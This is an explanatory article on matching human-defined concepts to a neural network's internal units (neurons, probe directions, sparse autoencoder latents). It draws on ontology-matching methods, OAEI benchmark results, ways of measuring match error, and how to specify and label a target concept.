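# Matching a human-specified concept to a model's internal concepts and measuring the error

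## What is being matched to what

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Some of the numbers in between appear to correspond to things that people have words for. In concept matching, a person picks a concept, such as "request for medical advice", and asks which quantity inside the network represents it, if any does, and how wrong that answer might be. Since at least the 1980s, database researchers have worked on a related problem, which they call schema matching or ontology matching. They try to find the terms that mean the same thing in two vocabularies that different people built independently. Parts of what they learned carry over to networks.

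A wrong match can do harm. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a network predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. The prediction relies on a neuron that supposedly represents lung opacity, the whitish patches that an infection can cause on the image, but the neuron actually responds to hospital-specific markings. A doctor who trusts the label sees a sound medical reason for the prediction and may treat the patient accordingly.

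The neuron is invented, but *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) documented the conditions under which one could arise. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so the hospital alone was a strong clue to the diagnosis. A network could also identify the hospital for 99.98% of the Mount Sinai test images and 99.95% of the NIH ones, relying partly on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. A pneumonia network trained on both hospitals did well on new images from those two and clearly worse on images from a third system, in Indiana.

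A neuron could easily be mistaken for a pneumonia detector without responding to anything in the lungs. Zech and colleagues did not examine single neurons, but their image counts illustrate the problem. In the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH images, a hypothetical neuron that fired on every Mount Sinai image and no other would fire on 14,515 of the 15,868 images with pneumonia and on only a fifth of the rest.

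### Vocabularies and correspondences

In computer science, an ontology is a vocabulary for a domain together with a specification of what its terms mean. Shvaiko and Euzenat (2013), in *Ontology Matching*, use the word broadly, for anything from a plain set of terms to a theory written in logic. The main entries are classes, such as Book or Person, and they usually form a hierarchy, with Book as a subclass of Product. An instance is an individual member of a class. For example, Albert Camus's novel *La Chute* is an instance of Book. Like an ontology, a database schema, which lists the database's tables and columns, supplies a vocabulary and somewhat constrains the meaning of its terms, but it does not state explicitly what the data mean.

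Shvaiko and Euzenat imagine an online shop that buys another and has to combine the two product catalogues. One catalogue has the classes Book and Person where the other has Monograph and Human. A program called a matcher proposes correspondences between the two vocabularies. Each correspondence names an entity from each vocabulary, a relation between them and a confidence, usually a number from 0 to 1. The most familiar relation is equivalence. *Ontology Matching with Large Language Models and Prioritized Depth-First Search* (2025) gives a medical example, in which "clear cell sarcoma of soft tissue" in one vocabulary is equivalent to "clear cell sarcoma" in another. In the shop example, Book is more general than Monograph, a relation called subsumption. *Uncertainty in Automated Ontology Matching* (2023) also lists disjointness, where nothing falls under both terms, and overlap, where some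 things do. The relation matters because a program that treats Book and Monograph as equivalent will classify every book as a monograph, including novels.

Confidence is the vaguest of the four parts. Shvaiko and Euzenat treat it as a note attached to the correspondence, like the name of whoever proposed it. *Uncertainty in Automated Ontology Matching* builds it into the correspondence and describes it as the matcher's "belief". Under both definitions, a higher number means a likelier match, but matches with confidence 0.8 need not be right 80% of the time. Confidence also doesn't measure how much harm a mistake would do. *From Certified Pairs to a Certified Hub* (2026) points out that merging two ontologies on a high-confidence match can still make the result inconsistent, and therefore tests for consistency separately.

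A set of correspondences is called an alignment. According to Ontology Matching's *Terminology*, the glossary of a 2007 textbook, the term comes from the alignment of molecular sequences. It is unrelated to "alignment" in the sense of making AI systems safe.

### Activations and units

The smallest part of a network that could correspond to a concept is a neuron. It takes in several numbers x₁, …, xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple function σ:

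a = σ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of σ replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The result, a, is the neuron's activation on that input. Training adjusts the weights over many examples to improve the network's outputs, without anyone deciding what a given neuron is for.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor matches for a single concept. Researchers therefore also match concepts to directions. A direction is a fixed set of weights over all the neurons in a layer, and its value on an input is the weighted sum of their activations. If three neurons have activations 2, 0 and 1, and the direction's weights are 0.6, 0 and 0.8, its value is 2.0. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

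There are two common ways to find a useful direction. With a probe, somebody labels a set of inputs according to whether the concept is present, records the network's activations on them, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. The network itself stays as it was. A linear probe is a direction plus a threshold, and unlike a neuron it has a name from the start, that of the concept in its labels. (Whether the probe deserves the name is another matter, since it will also pick up anything that happens to accompany the concept in the training examples.)

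A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It is a second network, trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a long list. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, set out the standard form. Writing h for the list of activations in the layer, the SAE computes

z = σ(W(h − b)), and then ĥ = Vz + b

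where W, V and b are numbers that training adjusts. The training keeps ĥ close to h while holding most entries of z at zero. Each entry of z is a latent, and a latent is active when its value is above zero. For a sense of scale, O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde (2025), in *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders*, used SAEs for Google's language model Gemma 2 that had about 16,400 latents per layer, with an average of 13 to 23 active at once. Many researchers call latents "features", which invites confusion. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reserves "feature" for a concept that the model really works with and "latent" for the direction that the SAE learned. Whether a given latent encodes a given feature is then a question with a possible answer of no.

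Neurons, directions, probe outputs and SAE latents can all be matched to concepts because each assigns a single number to every input. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as any such function of the input, which excludes larger components whose output is not a single number. It also treats a concept as a function c(x), the probability that the concept is present in input x. The unit's activation on the same input is f(x). Because both functions return a number for each input, they can be compared by evaluating them on a shared collection of inputs, called a probing dataset.

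### The two problems side by side

*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) lists several kinds of evidence that an ontology matcher can use: entity labels, the structure of the hierarchy, the instances of each class, and axioms, which are logical statements that a reasoning program can act on. Most of these have no direct counterpart in a neural network.

| | Term in an ontology | Unit in a network |
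|---|---|---|
| Name | A label | None, unless somebody adds one |
| Definition | Often a text or a set of axioms | A formula for computing the activation |
| Hierarchy | Explicit classes and subclasses | None supplied |
| Examples | The instances on record | An activation on any input |
| Consequences | What follows logically from the axioms | How the output changes when somebody alters the unit |

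The most obvious difference is that a model's discovered features come without names. *MedSAE* (2025), which trains an SAE on a chest X-ray model, calls naming these features and tying them to a meaning a major challenge across the medical work in this area. O'Reilly and colleagues took ontologies from a shared test for matchers, with 867 classes in all and 174 reference correspondences, and fed a short text about each class to Gemma 2 to see whether corresponding classes activated similar latents. The correlation was 0.09 for brief English descriptions. It rose to 0.39, the best result, when they kept only the latents that an English description and its French translation had in common. The latents therefore hold some information about which classes correspond, but they were hard to recognise. For the class Author, three latents remained after averaging English and Chinese, and their automatically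 generated descriptions concerned the token "Sant", numerical outputs and the token "N".

Names can mislead, however. *Consistency Is Not Coherence* (2026), a paper on matching defence ontologies, describes two classes that are both called "Event". One covers happenings that last for some time and have participants, and the other covers an instantaneous boundary in time. Two language models, asked to pick the best match from a pool of candidates, both chose the class with the same name. The test had only twelve queries, but older matchers made the same mistake. The X-ray neuron leads to this mistake in a different way, because somebody named it "lung opacity" afterwards and the name then made the match seem convincing.

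Networks have two advantages over ontologies. A researcher can compute a unit's activation on any input, including one written to settle a doubtful case, whereas an ontology has only the instances that somebody recorded, and there may be few or none. A researcher can also change the unit's activation during a computation and observe the effect on the output. Ontology matching has no close equivalent, though checking the logical consequences of a match serves a similar purpose.

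I think the deeper difference from ontology matching is where the two vocabularies come from. In ontology matching, people wrote both ontologies, usually to describe the same domain to other people, so it is reasonable to expect many of the terms to have counterparts. A model's units come from training, and Klotz and colleagues stress that nothing guarantees they will line up with concepts that people find meaningful. A particular concept may correspond to a combination of units, or it may have no counterpart.

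### What "error" can mean

A reported match error of 10% could measure how often the unit and the concept disagree on inputs, how likely it is that the wrong unit was chosen, or how far the model's use of the unit differs from what the concept would suggest. These are separate quantities, and evidence about one can be nearly useless for estimating another.

Disagreement on inputs is the easiest to illustrate. For example, 500 of 10,000 messages to a chatbot might ask for medical advice. A unit might also fire on 500 of the 10,000 messages, but only 300 of those ask for medical advice.

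| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Unit does not fire | 200 | 9,300 | 9,500 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The table's proportions come from a simulation by Yan and colleagues. An activation is a number, so someone has to choose the level above which the unit counts as firing. The simulation treats the top 5% of activations as firing, which is why the total is 500. The two cells with 200 messages show different errors. In one the unit misses real requests, and in the other it fires on something else, perhaps on people who describe an illness without asking for anything. The counts also depend on the 10,000 messages used. Messages from another source could give a different table, much as the pneumonia network did worse in Indiana.

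The risk of choosing the wrong unit depends on the other candidates. Each unit has its own table, so a search through an SAE with 16,400 latents compares 16,400 tables and keeps the best one, and some will look good by chance. Klotz and colleagues found that larger SAEs reach higher matching scores partly because they offer more candidates, and they correct for this by subtracting the score that an SAE with random weights achieves. A unit that often disagrees with the labels may still be the right choice if every other candidate is much worse. But a neuron for lung opacity and a neuron for hospital markings might agree with the labels equally well on one collection of X-rays, and that agreement then gives no basis for choosing between them, even if both make few mistakes.

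Yan and colleagues study this kind of uncertainty in the opposite direction, starting from a neuron and searching for its concept. They draw many new samples from the probing dataset, repeat the search on each, and count how often it picks the same concept. This reveals when the choice depends on a few inputs. But if the hospital markings accompany opacity throughout the original dataset, they will also accompany it in every new sample, so resampling cannot distinguish the two.

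A network can encode information that it doesn't use to produce its output. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) distinguishes concepts that a neuron encodes from concepts that the model uses. It examined explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Even among the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 rated as well explained, the explanations poorly predicted when a neuron would fire. Intervening on the neurons produced no evidence that they had the causal role the explanations implied.

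In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used 230,697 chest X-rays to test how well a linear probe could read 24 patient characteristics from the networks' activations. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Then, for each characteristic, they removed the part of the activations it could linearly predict, retrained a simple classifier for medical findings such as pneumonia, and measured how much the classifier's score fell. The patient's sex was the easiest characteristic to read, at 0.942, yet removing it lowered the score by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to read, at 0.774, but removing it lowered the score the most, by 0.018. These losses are small, and Kim and colleagues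 describe them as statistical dependence on a linear signal, without claiming causation. Still, a unit that tracked the patient's sex almost perfectly would reveal almost nothing about how the classifier reaches its findings.

A neuron's effect on the output does not confirm that its name is correct either. In the hypothetical X-ray case, the prediction depends on the neuron, so switching it off would lower the predicted probability of pneumonia. A doctor would expect the same result from a neuron that detects lung opacity.

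## How ontology matchers work and how well they do

Ontology matchers can draw on names, structure, instances and logical meaning, but none of these is enough to automate matching completely. In *A survey of approaches to automatic schema matching*, Rahm and Bernstein (2001) argue that in general no program can find every match between two database schemas, because designers don't write down everything a schema means. A matcher should therefore propose candidates for a person to accept, reject or change.

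### Names

The simplest matcher pairs entities whose names are identical. Other matchers find more pairs by expanding abbreviations, so that CName becomes "customer name", or by looking up synonyms such as "car" and "automobile" in a dictionary. They can also measure how similar two spellings are, which would pair ShipTo with Ship2. Rahm and Bernstein suggest using the comments that designers leave in a schema as well. For example, the comment "employee name" beside a column with the cryptic name "empn" makes it easy to match that column with another schema's "name".

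Different things can share a name, like the two classes called "Event". Synonyms can also mislead a matcher that chains them. A dictionary might give "deliver" and "ship" a similarity of 0.9, and "ship" and "boat" the same. Multiplying the two would give "deliver" and "boat" a similarity of 0.81, although their meanings are unrelated.

### Structure

Structural methods assume that matching entities tend to have matching neighbours. *Similarity Flooding* (Melnik, Garcia-Molina and Rahm, 2002) presents an algorithm based on this assumption. It treats each vocabulary as a graph, with entities as nodes and labelled arrows for the relations between them. The algorithm gives a starting similarity to every pair made of one node from each graph, then repeatedly adds some of each pair's similarity to that of its neighbouring pairs. Two pairs are neighbours if, in both graphs, an arrow with the same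 label leads from the node in the first pair to the node in the second.

Suppose that in one of the two shop catalogues an arrow labelled "creator" leads from Book to Person, and in the other an arrow with the same label leads from Monograph to Human. The algorithm ignores the class names, so all four possible pairs start with a similarity of 1. Book–Monograph and Person–Human are neighbours, because following "creator" in both graphs leads from the first pair to the second. The algorithm adds each neighbour's similarity to the other's, so both pairs reach 2. Each crossed pair, Book–Human and Person–Monograph, combines the start of one arrow with the end of the other, so it has no neighbours and stays at 1. The algorithm then divides all four similarities by the largest, 2, and begins the next round.

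| Pair | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book–Monograph | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Person–Human | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Book–Human | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Person–Monograph | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Writing σ(x, y) for the similarity of nodes x and y, each round computes

σ_new(x, y) = σ(x, y) + Σ w · σ(x′, y′)

where the sum runs over the neighbouring pairs (x′, y′), and then divides by the largest result. The weight w is 1 in the example. When several arrows with the same label leave a pair, they share that weight equally. The rounds stop once the values barely change.

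The direction of the arrows made the difference here, not the class names. If the arrows had no direction, the two crossed pairs would also be neighbours, and all four pairs would stay equal.

In practice the starting values usually come from names. Melnik and colleagues matched two small staff databases, starting with a comparison of spellings that gave the column Dept a similarity of 0.66 to both DeptNo and DeptName. Flooding broke the tie in favour of DeptName because Dept and DeptName both contain text, and other columns had already raised the similarity between the two databases' text types. The algorithm also matched the table Personnel to the table Employee, whose names have almost nothing in common. It reduced 1,705 possible pairs of nodes to 12, though a few of those were useless, such as the match between the nodes named "Column" in the two graphs.

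### Instances

If two vocabularies describe some of the same objects, a matcher can compare which objects fall under each term. For example, if Book contains 50 items and Monograph contains 40, and 36 items are in both, the overlap is 36 out of 54 distinct items, or 0.67.

When there are no shared objects, a matcher can still compare what the entries look like. Rahm and Bernstein suggest comparing typical words, the range of numerical values, and patterns such as telephone number or postcode formats. In a staff database much like the one above, Dept, DeptName and EmpName all contain text, so a matcher using only data types could pair Dept with either of the other two. The entries would show that DeptName is the match, because it lists departments and EmpName lists people.

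LSD, a system from the University of Washington, learns such patterns from one data source that a person has matched to a shared schema by hand. It trains several classifiers on that source's entries and uses them to match new sources. A further classifier learns how much weight to give each of the others. Probing is very similar, but it trains on a network's activations instead of database entries.

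### Logical meaning

S-Match, a system from the University of Trento, outputs a logical relation between two categories, while most matchers output a similarity score, such as 0.8, which doesn't show which category is broader. S-Match derives the relation from the concepts behind the labels and each label's position in the structure (Giunchiglia, Yatskevich and Shvaiko, 2007, *Semantic Matching*). Suppose one shop files "novels" under "French", and another has a category called "fiction". S-Match turns the first category into the formula *French AND novel* and learns from a dictionary that every novel is fiction. It then reports the first category as more specific, because every item in it belongs in the second but not the other way round.

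The method still depends on words, because its logic starts from facts in the dictionary, which would have none for a category called "X17".

Matchers have relied mainly on names from early on. Six of the seven prototypes that Rahm and Bernstein compared in 2001 used names, and only two used instances. In 2013, Shvaiko and Euzenat found that matchers still rarely used instances or logic, and that most relied only on names and structure.

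### From scores to an alignment

A matcher that uses several kinds of evidence has to combine their scores, usually by taking a weighted average. A user sets the weights, or the system learns them from earlier matches. Averages work badly when some of the evidence is missing. For example, candidate A might score 0.9 on its name and 0.9 on its description but have no recorded place in a hierarchy, which counts as 0. With equal weights, its average is 0.6. Candidate B scores 0.7 on all three and wins, even though A scored higher on both name and description.

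Qiang, Wang and Taylor (2025), in *Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025*, avoid this by combining ranks. Each kind of evidence produces a ranked list, and a candidate gets 1/(k + rank) from each list, where k is a constant, often 60. With k = 60, A ranks first in two lists and second in one, so its total is 0.0489, slightly higher than B's 0.0487. But the total no longer indicates how likely the match is to be right.

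The next step is to decide which pairs to keep. A threshold discards every pair that scores below some value, and the choice of value can matter a lot. *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on vocabularies for reusing materials, in which a system called Matcha proposed 39 correct correspondences and 222 wrong ones. Discarding everything below 0.9 removed 176 of the wrong ones and none of the correct ones. For LogMap, another system in the same test, the best threshold was 0.5. The organisers found both values by comparing the output with the known answers. Somebody matching two new vocabularies would not have those answers, nor would somebody matching a new concept to a new network.

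A matcher can also require that each entity have at most one partner. Melnik and colleagues show with another four-node example that this still leaves a choice:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1.0 | 0.81 |
| a₂ | 0.54 | 0.27 |

Pairing a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁ gives the highest total, 1.35, but it separates the best pair in the table, a₁ and b₁. Keeping that pair together leaves a₂ with b₂, for a total of 1.27. This is a "stable marriage", meaning that no two entities would both score higher with each other than with their current partners. A threshold of 0.5 would keep three of the four pairs. All three rules use the same similarity scores, so an error in the final alignment may come from the selection rule even when the scores are good.

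One-to-one assignment makes sense for two catalogues that each list a concept once, but it is riskier for a network, where several units may share a concept.

### How well matchers do

The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) grew out of two contests in 2004 and now tests matchers every year. A typical test has two ontologies and a reference alignment, the set of correspondences that the organisers treat as correct. Precision is the share of a matcher's proposed correspondences that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that the matcher finds. The F-measure, or F1, combines precision P and recall R into 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low.

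The 2025 campaign had 12 tracks, each covering a domain or a kind of matching, and 20 participating systems. On most tracks, developers could see the reference alignment beforehand and the rules allowed them to tune their systems to it, so the scores may somewhat overstate how well the systems perform.

| Track | Task | Best F-measure | F-measure from identical names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | Match mouse anatomy to human anatomy | 0.941 (Matcha) | 0.766 |
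| Conference | Match seven ontologies about organising conferences, in pairs | 0.65 (ALIN) | 0.53 |
| Multifarm | Match the conference ontologies across languages | 0.44 (LSMatch-Multilingual) | Not reported |

Simple string comparison can find many of the matches in the anatomy task because, according to OAEI's *Anatomy* (2026), people had harmonised the two ontologies by hand. The ontologies have 2,744 and 3,304 classes, which makes about nine million possible pairs. A program that only pairs identical names found 62% of the reference correspondences and made almost no mistakes, while Matcha found 93% with a precision of 95%.

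OAEI therefore also reports recall+, which measures how many of the harder matches a system finds, meaning those whose names differ by more than minor formatting.

| System | F-measure | Recall | Recall+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matcha | 0.941 | 0.931 | 0.82 |
| LogMap-Bio | 0.898 | 0.911 | 0.766 |
| Agent-OM | 0.92 | 0.883 | 0.698 |
| LogMap | 0.881 | 0.848 | 0.602 |
| LogMapLLM | 0.899 | 0.842 | 0.588 |
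| LogMapLt | 0.828 | 0.728 | 0.288 |
| LSMatch | 0.761 | 0.634 | 0.037 |
| Identical names only | 0.766 | 0.622 | 0 |

LogMapLt missed more than 70% of the matches that required more than comparing names, despite a seemingly respectable F-measure of 0.828. LSMatch missed nearly all of them. Matcha did much better, so systems can find these harder matches, but recall+ doesn't distinguish matches found through structure from those found through a good list of synonyms.

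Progress on this track has been slow. Shvaiko and Euzenat reported that the best F-measure stayed around 0.86 from 2007 to 2010, when matching identical names alone gave 0.76. Matcha's 0.941 was unchanged from the year before (OAEI, 2025). Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues describe a "performance plateau" among existing strategies and note that established teams prefer to work on newer tracks.

The conference ontologies are much smaller, but their seven groups of designers could each describe a conference differently. ALIN's F1 of 0.65 came from a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 0.68, so more than a third of its matches were wrong and it missed about a third of the right ones. LogMap scored 0.64, with fewer but more reliable matches. These figures use each system's best threshold. They also depend on the version of the reference, and LogMap scored 0.68 against an older one.

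OAEI's *2026 Campaign* (2026) adds a track on defence and security ontologies and keeps the anatomy, multilingual and pharmacogenomics tracks. Results were due by the end of September 2026, and a workshop was planned for late October. The overview of the previous campaign, published on 22 December 2025, appears to be the latest full set of results.

### Matchers built on language models

Two newcomers to the anatomy track use large language models in different ways. LogMapLLM adds a language model to LogMap, an older system, and uses it only to check matches that LogMap flags as doubtful. On anatomy, this raised precision from 0.917 to 0.964, while recall fell from 0.848 to 0.842. This is roughly the effect to expect from a filter, which can reject wrong matches but cannot find new ones. LogMapLLM also had the best F-measure on two of the five biomedical matching tasks in the setting without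 training examples.

Agent-OM gives language models a larger role. It collects each entity's name, description and place in the hierarchy, and a text-embedding model turns these into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar. Starting from each ontology in turn, the system picks the best few candidates for each entity and a language model checks them. Agent-OM came second on anatomy, with an F-measure of 0.92, but its recall+ was only fifth best, behind Matcha and three other systems that don't rely mainly on a language model.

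Its clearest gains were in matching across languages. On a set of archaeological vocabularies, it had the best average F-measure, though this was still poor at 0.33, and it was the first system to propose any matches between the French and Italian versions.

The choice of model makes a large difference. For the biomedical tasks, which involve very large ontologies, Qiang and colleagues used a cheaper version of Agent-OM built on Llama 3 8B, a small open model. It scored only 0.211 on a set of cancer terms, compared with 0.670 for the lightweight LogMapLt. They warn that the small model may treat "A is a subclass of B" and "B is a subclass of A" as a contradiction, when together they mean that A and B are equivalent. Even the full version used GPT-4o from May 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since, so these results are a weak guide to what a language-model matcher could do now.

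Even a better model would need meaningful text to match concepts. Some ontologies use codes as names, and Qiang and colleagues found that these codes carry no meaning for a language model and may confuse it. They suggest removing references to entities named this way, or extending the system to look up what the codes stand for.

### Matching without names

The multilingual track is a rough test of how much matchers depend on labels, because translating an ontology changes its labels but not its hierarchy or logical statements. A matcher that relied mainly on structure should therefore do about as well on the translated ontologies. LogMap's recall was 0.56 on the English conference ontologies and 0.10 across languages, although its precision remained high. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because the organisers scored the multilingual test only on pairs that include at least one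 of two particular ontologies, but such a large drop is hard to explain unless LogMap relies heavily on labels.

The entities in the pharmacogenomics track have no names. Each is a statement linking a drug, a genetic factor and an effect, for example that codeine does not have the expected effect in patients with a certain version of the gene CYP2D6. A matcher has to recognise two statements as the same, or as related, by comparing their parts, which do have names. The full task has 50,435 statements, and the smallest version uses a tenth of them.

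No team entered this track in 2025. The organisers ran several of the submitted systems on it anyway, and none produced the required matches. Three of them crashed. LogMap ran but matched no statements, so the organisers added labels to test whether their absence was the cause. Every version of LogMap then found matches. Changing the drugs, genes and effects attached to a statement did not change the result, so LogMap was apparently matching the labels and ignoring the content.

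Matcha ran out of memory on the real tasks but could match two unlabelled statements when they were its only input. A statement and its parts are linked in both directions. Deleting one link made the match disappear, but deleting both restored it. The systems were not built to match without names, and some of the failures were ordinary engineering problems, so the track doesn't prove that such matching is impossible.

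Like the unlabelled statements, a network's units have no names. A researcher could ask a language model to name each unit and then match the names, but each name would be an unverified claim about what the unit represents. Ontology matching's methods for comparing instances and structure are therefore more useful here. The field's high scores do not carry over, because most of them came from systems that rely heavily on names.

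Instance-based methods transfer most directly, because a researcher can run any labelled example through the network and record what each unit does. Structural methods need more preparation, because the researcher has to specify several related concepts and decide what counts as an arrow between two units. An arrow could mean that two units tend to fire on the same inputs, but that relation has no direction, and undirected links could not separate the right pairs from the wrong ones in the four-node example. An arrow could instead represent the weights that connect one layer to the next, which do have a direction.

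SemInt, an early system from Northwestern University that Rahm and Bernstein describe, matched database columns without using their names. It described each column by up to 20 numbers between 0 and 1, based on properties such as data type, length and average value, and treated columns with similar numbers as likely matches. Measuring the distance between these descriptions worked well for almost identical columns. A small neural network was better at recognising matches between columns that differed more, but it returned a group of similar columns, and the user had to pick the right one.

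## Specifying the target concept and labelling examples of it

Instance-based matching needs labelled examples, and whoever labels them has to decide what the concept includes. Two people could disagree about whether a question about a sick dog is a "request for medical advice", and their different labels might change which unit matches best.

### What a specification contains

Political scientists have the same problem when they classify news reports. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, distinguish three levels of definition: the bare word, a dictionary entry, and a definition written for a particular purpose. They compare the codebooks, or written instructions, of four projects that record protests. One codebook includes labour strikes, which another explicitly excludes. One requires at least three participants, while another sets no minimum. Some of these projects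 would classify a report of angry young people smashing shop windows as a protest, but others would not. None of the four definitions is wrong, because the projects study different things.

*Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) proposes a standard format for codebook entries. Each entry has a label, a short definition, notes on what else belongs and what does not, and positive and negative examples. The paper's entry for "riot", from a project on political violence in Pakistan, covers violent clashes between groups but not a crowd fighting the police, which belongs to a separate class. The negative example is a mob that beat police officers during a raid on a gambling den.

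Matching a concept to a network requires two more parts: the concept's relations to other concepts, and the population of inputs. A specification of "request for medical advice" might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | The user asks what to do about a particular person's health |
| Positive examples | "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" "My son has had a fever for three days. Should he see a doctor?" |
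| Negative examples | "How does ibuprofen work?" "I have a headache, so please keep your answer short." |
| Boundary cases | "My ankle has swollen up. Any thoughts?" counts. A question about a character in a novel does not. |
| Near neighbours to exclude | Medical facts, advice about pets, health insurance, emotional support |
| Relations | Narrower than "request for advice", broader than "question about a dose" |
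| Population | Single English messages from adults to a general-purpose chatbot |

Negative examples that are close to the target concept matter because a unit that fires on any mention of illness, rather than on a narrower target concept, would still easily separate the positive examples from questions about cooking. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts in language models, includes "hard negatives" for this reason. These are texts written by a language model that use a related word in a sense outside the concept. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) compared three detectors on ten of the benchmark's concepts and found the largest differences on the hard negatives. There were only two to eight hard negatives per concept, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

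Rewriting a positive example to remove the concept gives an even closer comparison. For the concept "contrast", *PoolBench* (2026) replaces words such as "but" in a passage with neutral connecting words. The two versions share a topic and most of their vocabulary, so a probe cannot separate them by topic.

The population that examples are drawn from determines how common the concept is and which mistakes are possible. A pharmacy's chatbot would receive many more messages that resemble the concept but aren't examples of it than a general chatbot would, so the same unit could have much lower precision there.

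No specification can settle every case in advance. Halterman and Keith suggest two tests of whether a specification is complete enough. It should cover every aspect that experts in the field consider relevant, and two experts who label examples independently, using only the written specification, should agree almost perfectly. If they don't, their disagreements show which boundary cases to add.

### Where the labels come from

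*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen et al.) lists four sources of labels: existing datasets, human raters, another model, and inputs generated to contain the concept. The prices in the table come from three studies. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan et al. (2025) paid people to label images. In *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment*, Lushnei, Shumskyi et al. (2026) asked language models whether two terms had the same meaning. *MetaSteer* (2026) gives the cost of generating examples for a larger *AxBench*-style dataset.

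| Source | Reported cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Existing annotations | No new labelling | The concept is missing or has a different definition |
| Human raters | About $600 for one concept on a full image dataset, with three raters per image | 13% of answers wrong, even for clear concepts |
| Language model | $0.01 to $0.04 per 1,000 short true-or-false questions | The model applies its own idea of the concept |
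| Generated inputs | Less than $0.01 for 72 positive and 72 negative examples | The text does not fit its label, or is easier than real inputs |

Existing annotations limit the search to concepts that someone else chose to label. Several methods for naming neurons rely on Broden, a collection of images with labels for individual pixels. These methods did relatively poorly in the crowd-sourced study's preliminary comparison, probably because neurons in the later layers of the tested networks respond to concepts that Broden lacks, such as animal species.

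Human raters are expensive mainly because most concepts are rare, so a small random sample may contain no positive examples. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore picked images on which the neuron fired strongly and a cheap image model detected the concept, then weighted the results to correct for the selection bias. With 90 images and two raters per image, this reduced the cost to $0.72 per neuron-concept pair.

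A language model costs far less than a human coder, but it returns a plausible label even when the definition is vague. A human coder who doesn't know whether strikes count as protests will probably ask. Giving the model a full codebook doesn't entirely solve the problem. Halterman and Keith found that open models from 2024, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, often failed to follow codebooks, although training on human-labelled examples improved performance by up to 55%.

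Generated inputs come with labels, because the instruction to write about a concept also serves as the label. However, people may not have checked that the text follows the instruction. If half the generated examples are positive, the concept is also much more common in the set than in ordinary messages.

### When people disagree about the reference

Researchers in ontology matching long treated their reference alignments as certain. Three people did most of the work on the alignment for OAEI's conference ontologies, and every correspondence in it had a confidence of 1. In *Conference v2.0*, Cheatham and Hitzler (2014) asked 13 experts about the 168 correspondences that at least one of the better matchers had missed. A majority of the experts accepted 106 of them. All 13 agreed on nine, and they split seven to six on 40.

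The other 141 correspondences linked nearly identical names, so Cheatham and Hitzler assumed that the experts would accept them. Even with that assumption, individual experts had F-measures between 0.78 and 0.95 against the official reference. The best matcher of 2013 scored 0.74, so part of its apparent error may have been a reasonable difference of opinion. Cheatham and Hitzler also put the 168 questions to 40 crowd workers, at a cost of $134.40, and the workers' answers closely matched the experts'.

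OAEI now also scores matchers against an uncertain reference, in which each correspondence has a confidence equal to the share of people who accepted it. Discrete scoring treats a correspondence as correct if that share is at least 0.5 and as wrong otherwise. Continuous scoring uses the share itself. If b is the share of people who accepted a match and s is the matcher's confidence in it, the match adds

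b × s to the true positives,
s − b to the false positives if s is larger, and
b − s to the false negatives if b is larger.

In an example from OAEI (2025), 85% of people accept a match and a matcher proposes it with confidence 0.40. The match counts as 0.34 of a true positive and 0.45 of a false negative. Missing a match that nearly everyone accepts therefore adds more to the false-negative count than missing a disputed one.

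The 2025 F-measures, which Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues report, depend strongly on the scoring method:

| System | Original reference | Discrete | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIN | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| LogMap | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Matcha | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Agent-OM | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| MDMapper | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| LogMapLt | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| LSMatch | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

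The gap between the best and worst systems shrinks from 0.11 to 0.04. LSMatch proposes the same matches but moves from last place to joint second under continuous scoring, because people disputed many of the matches it missed.

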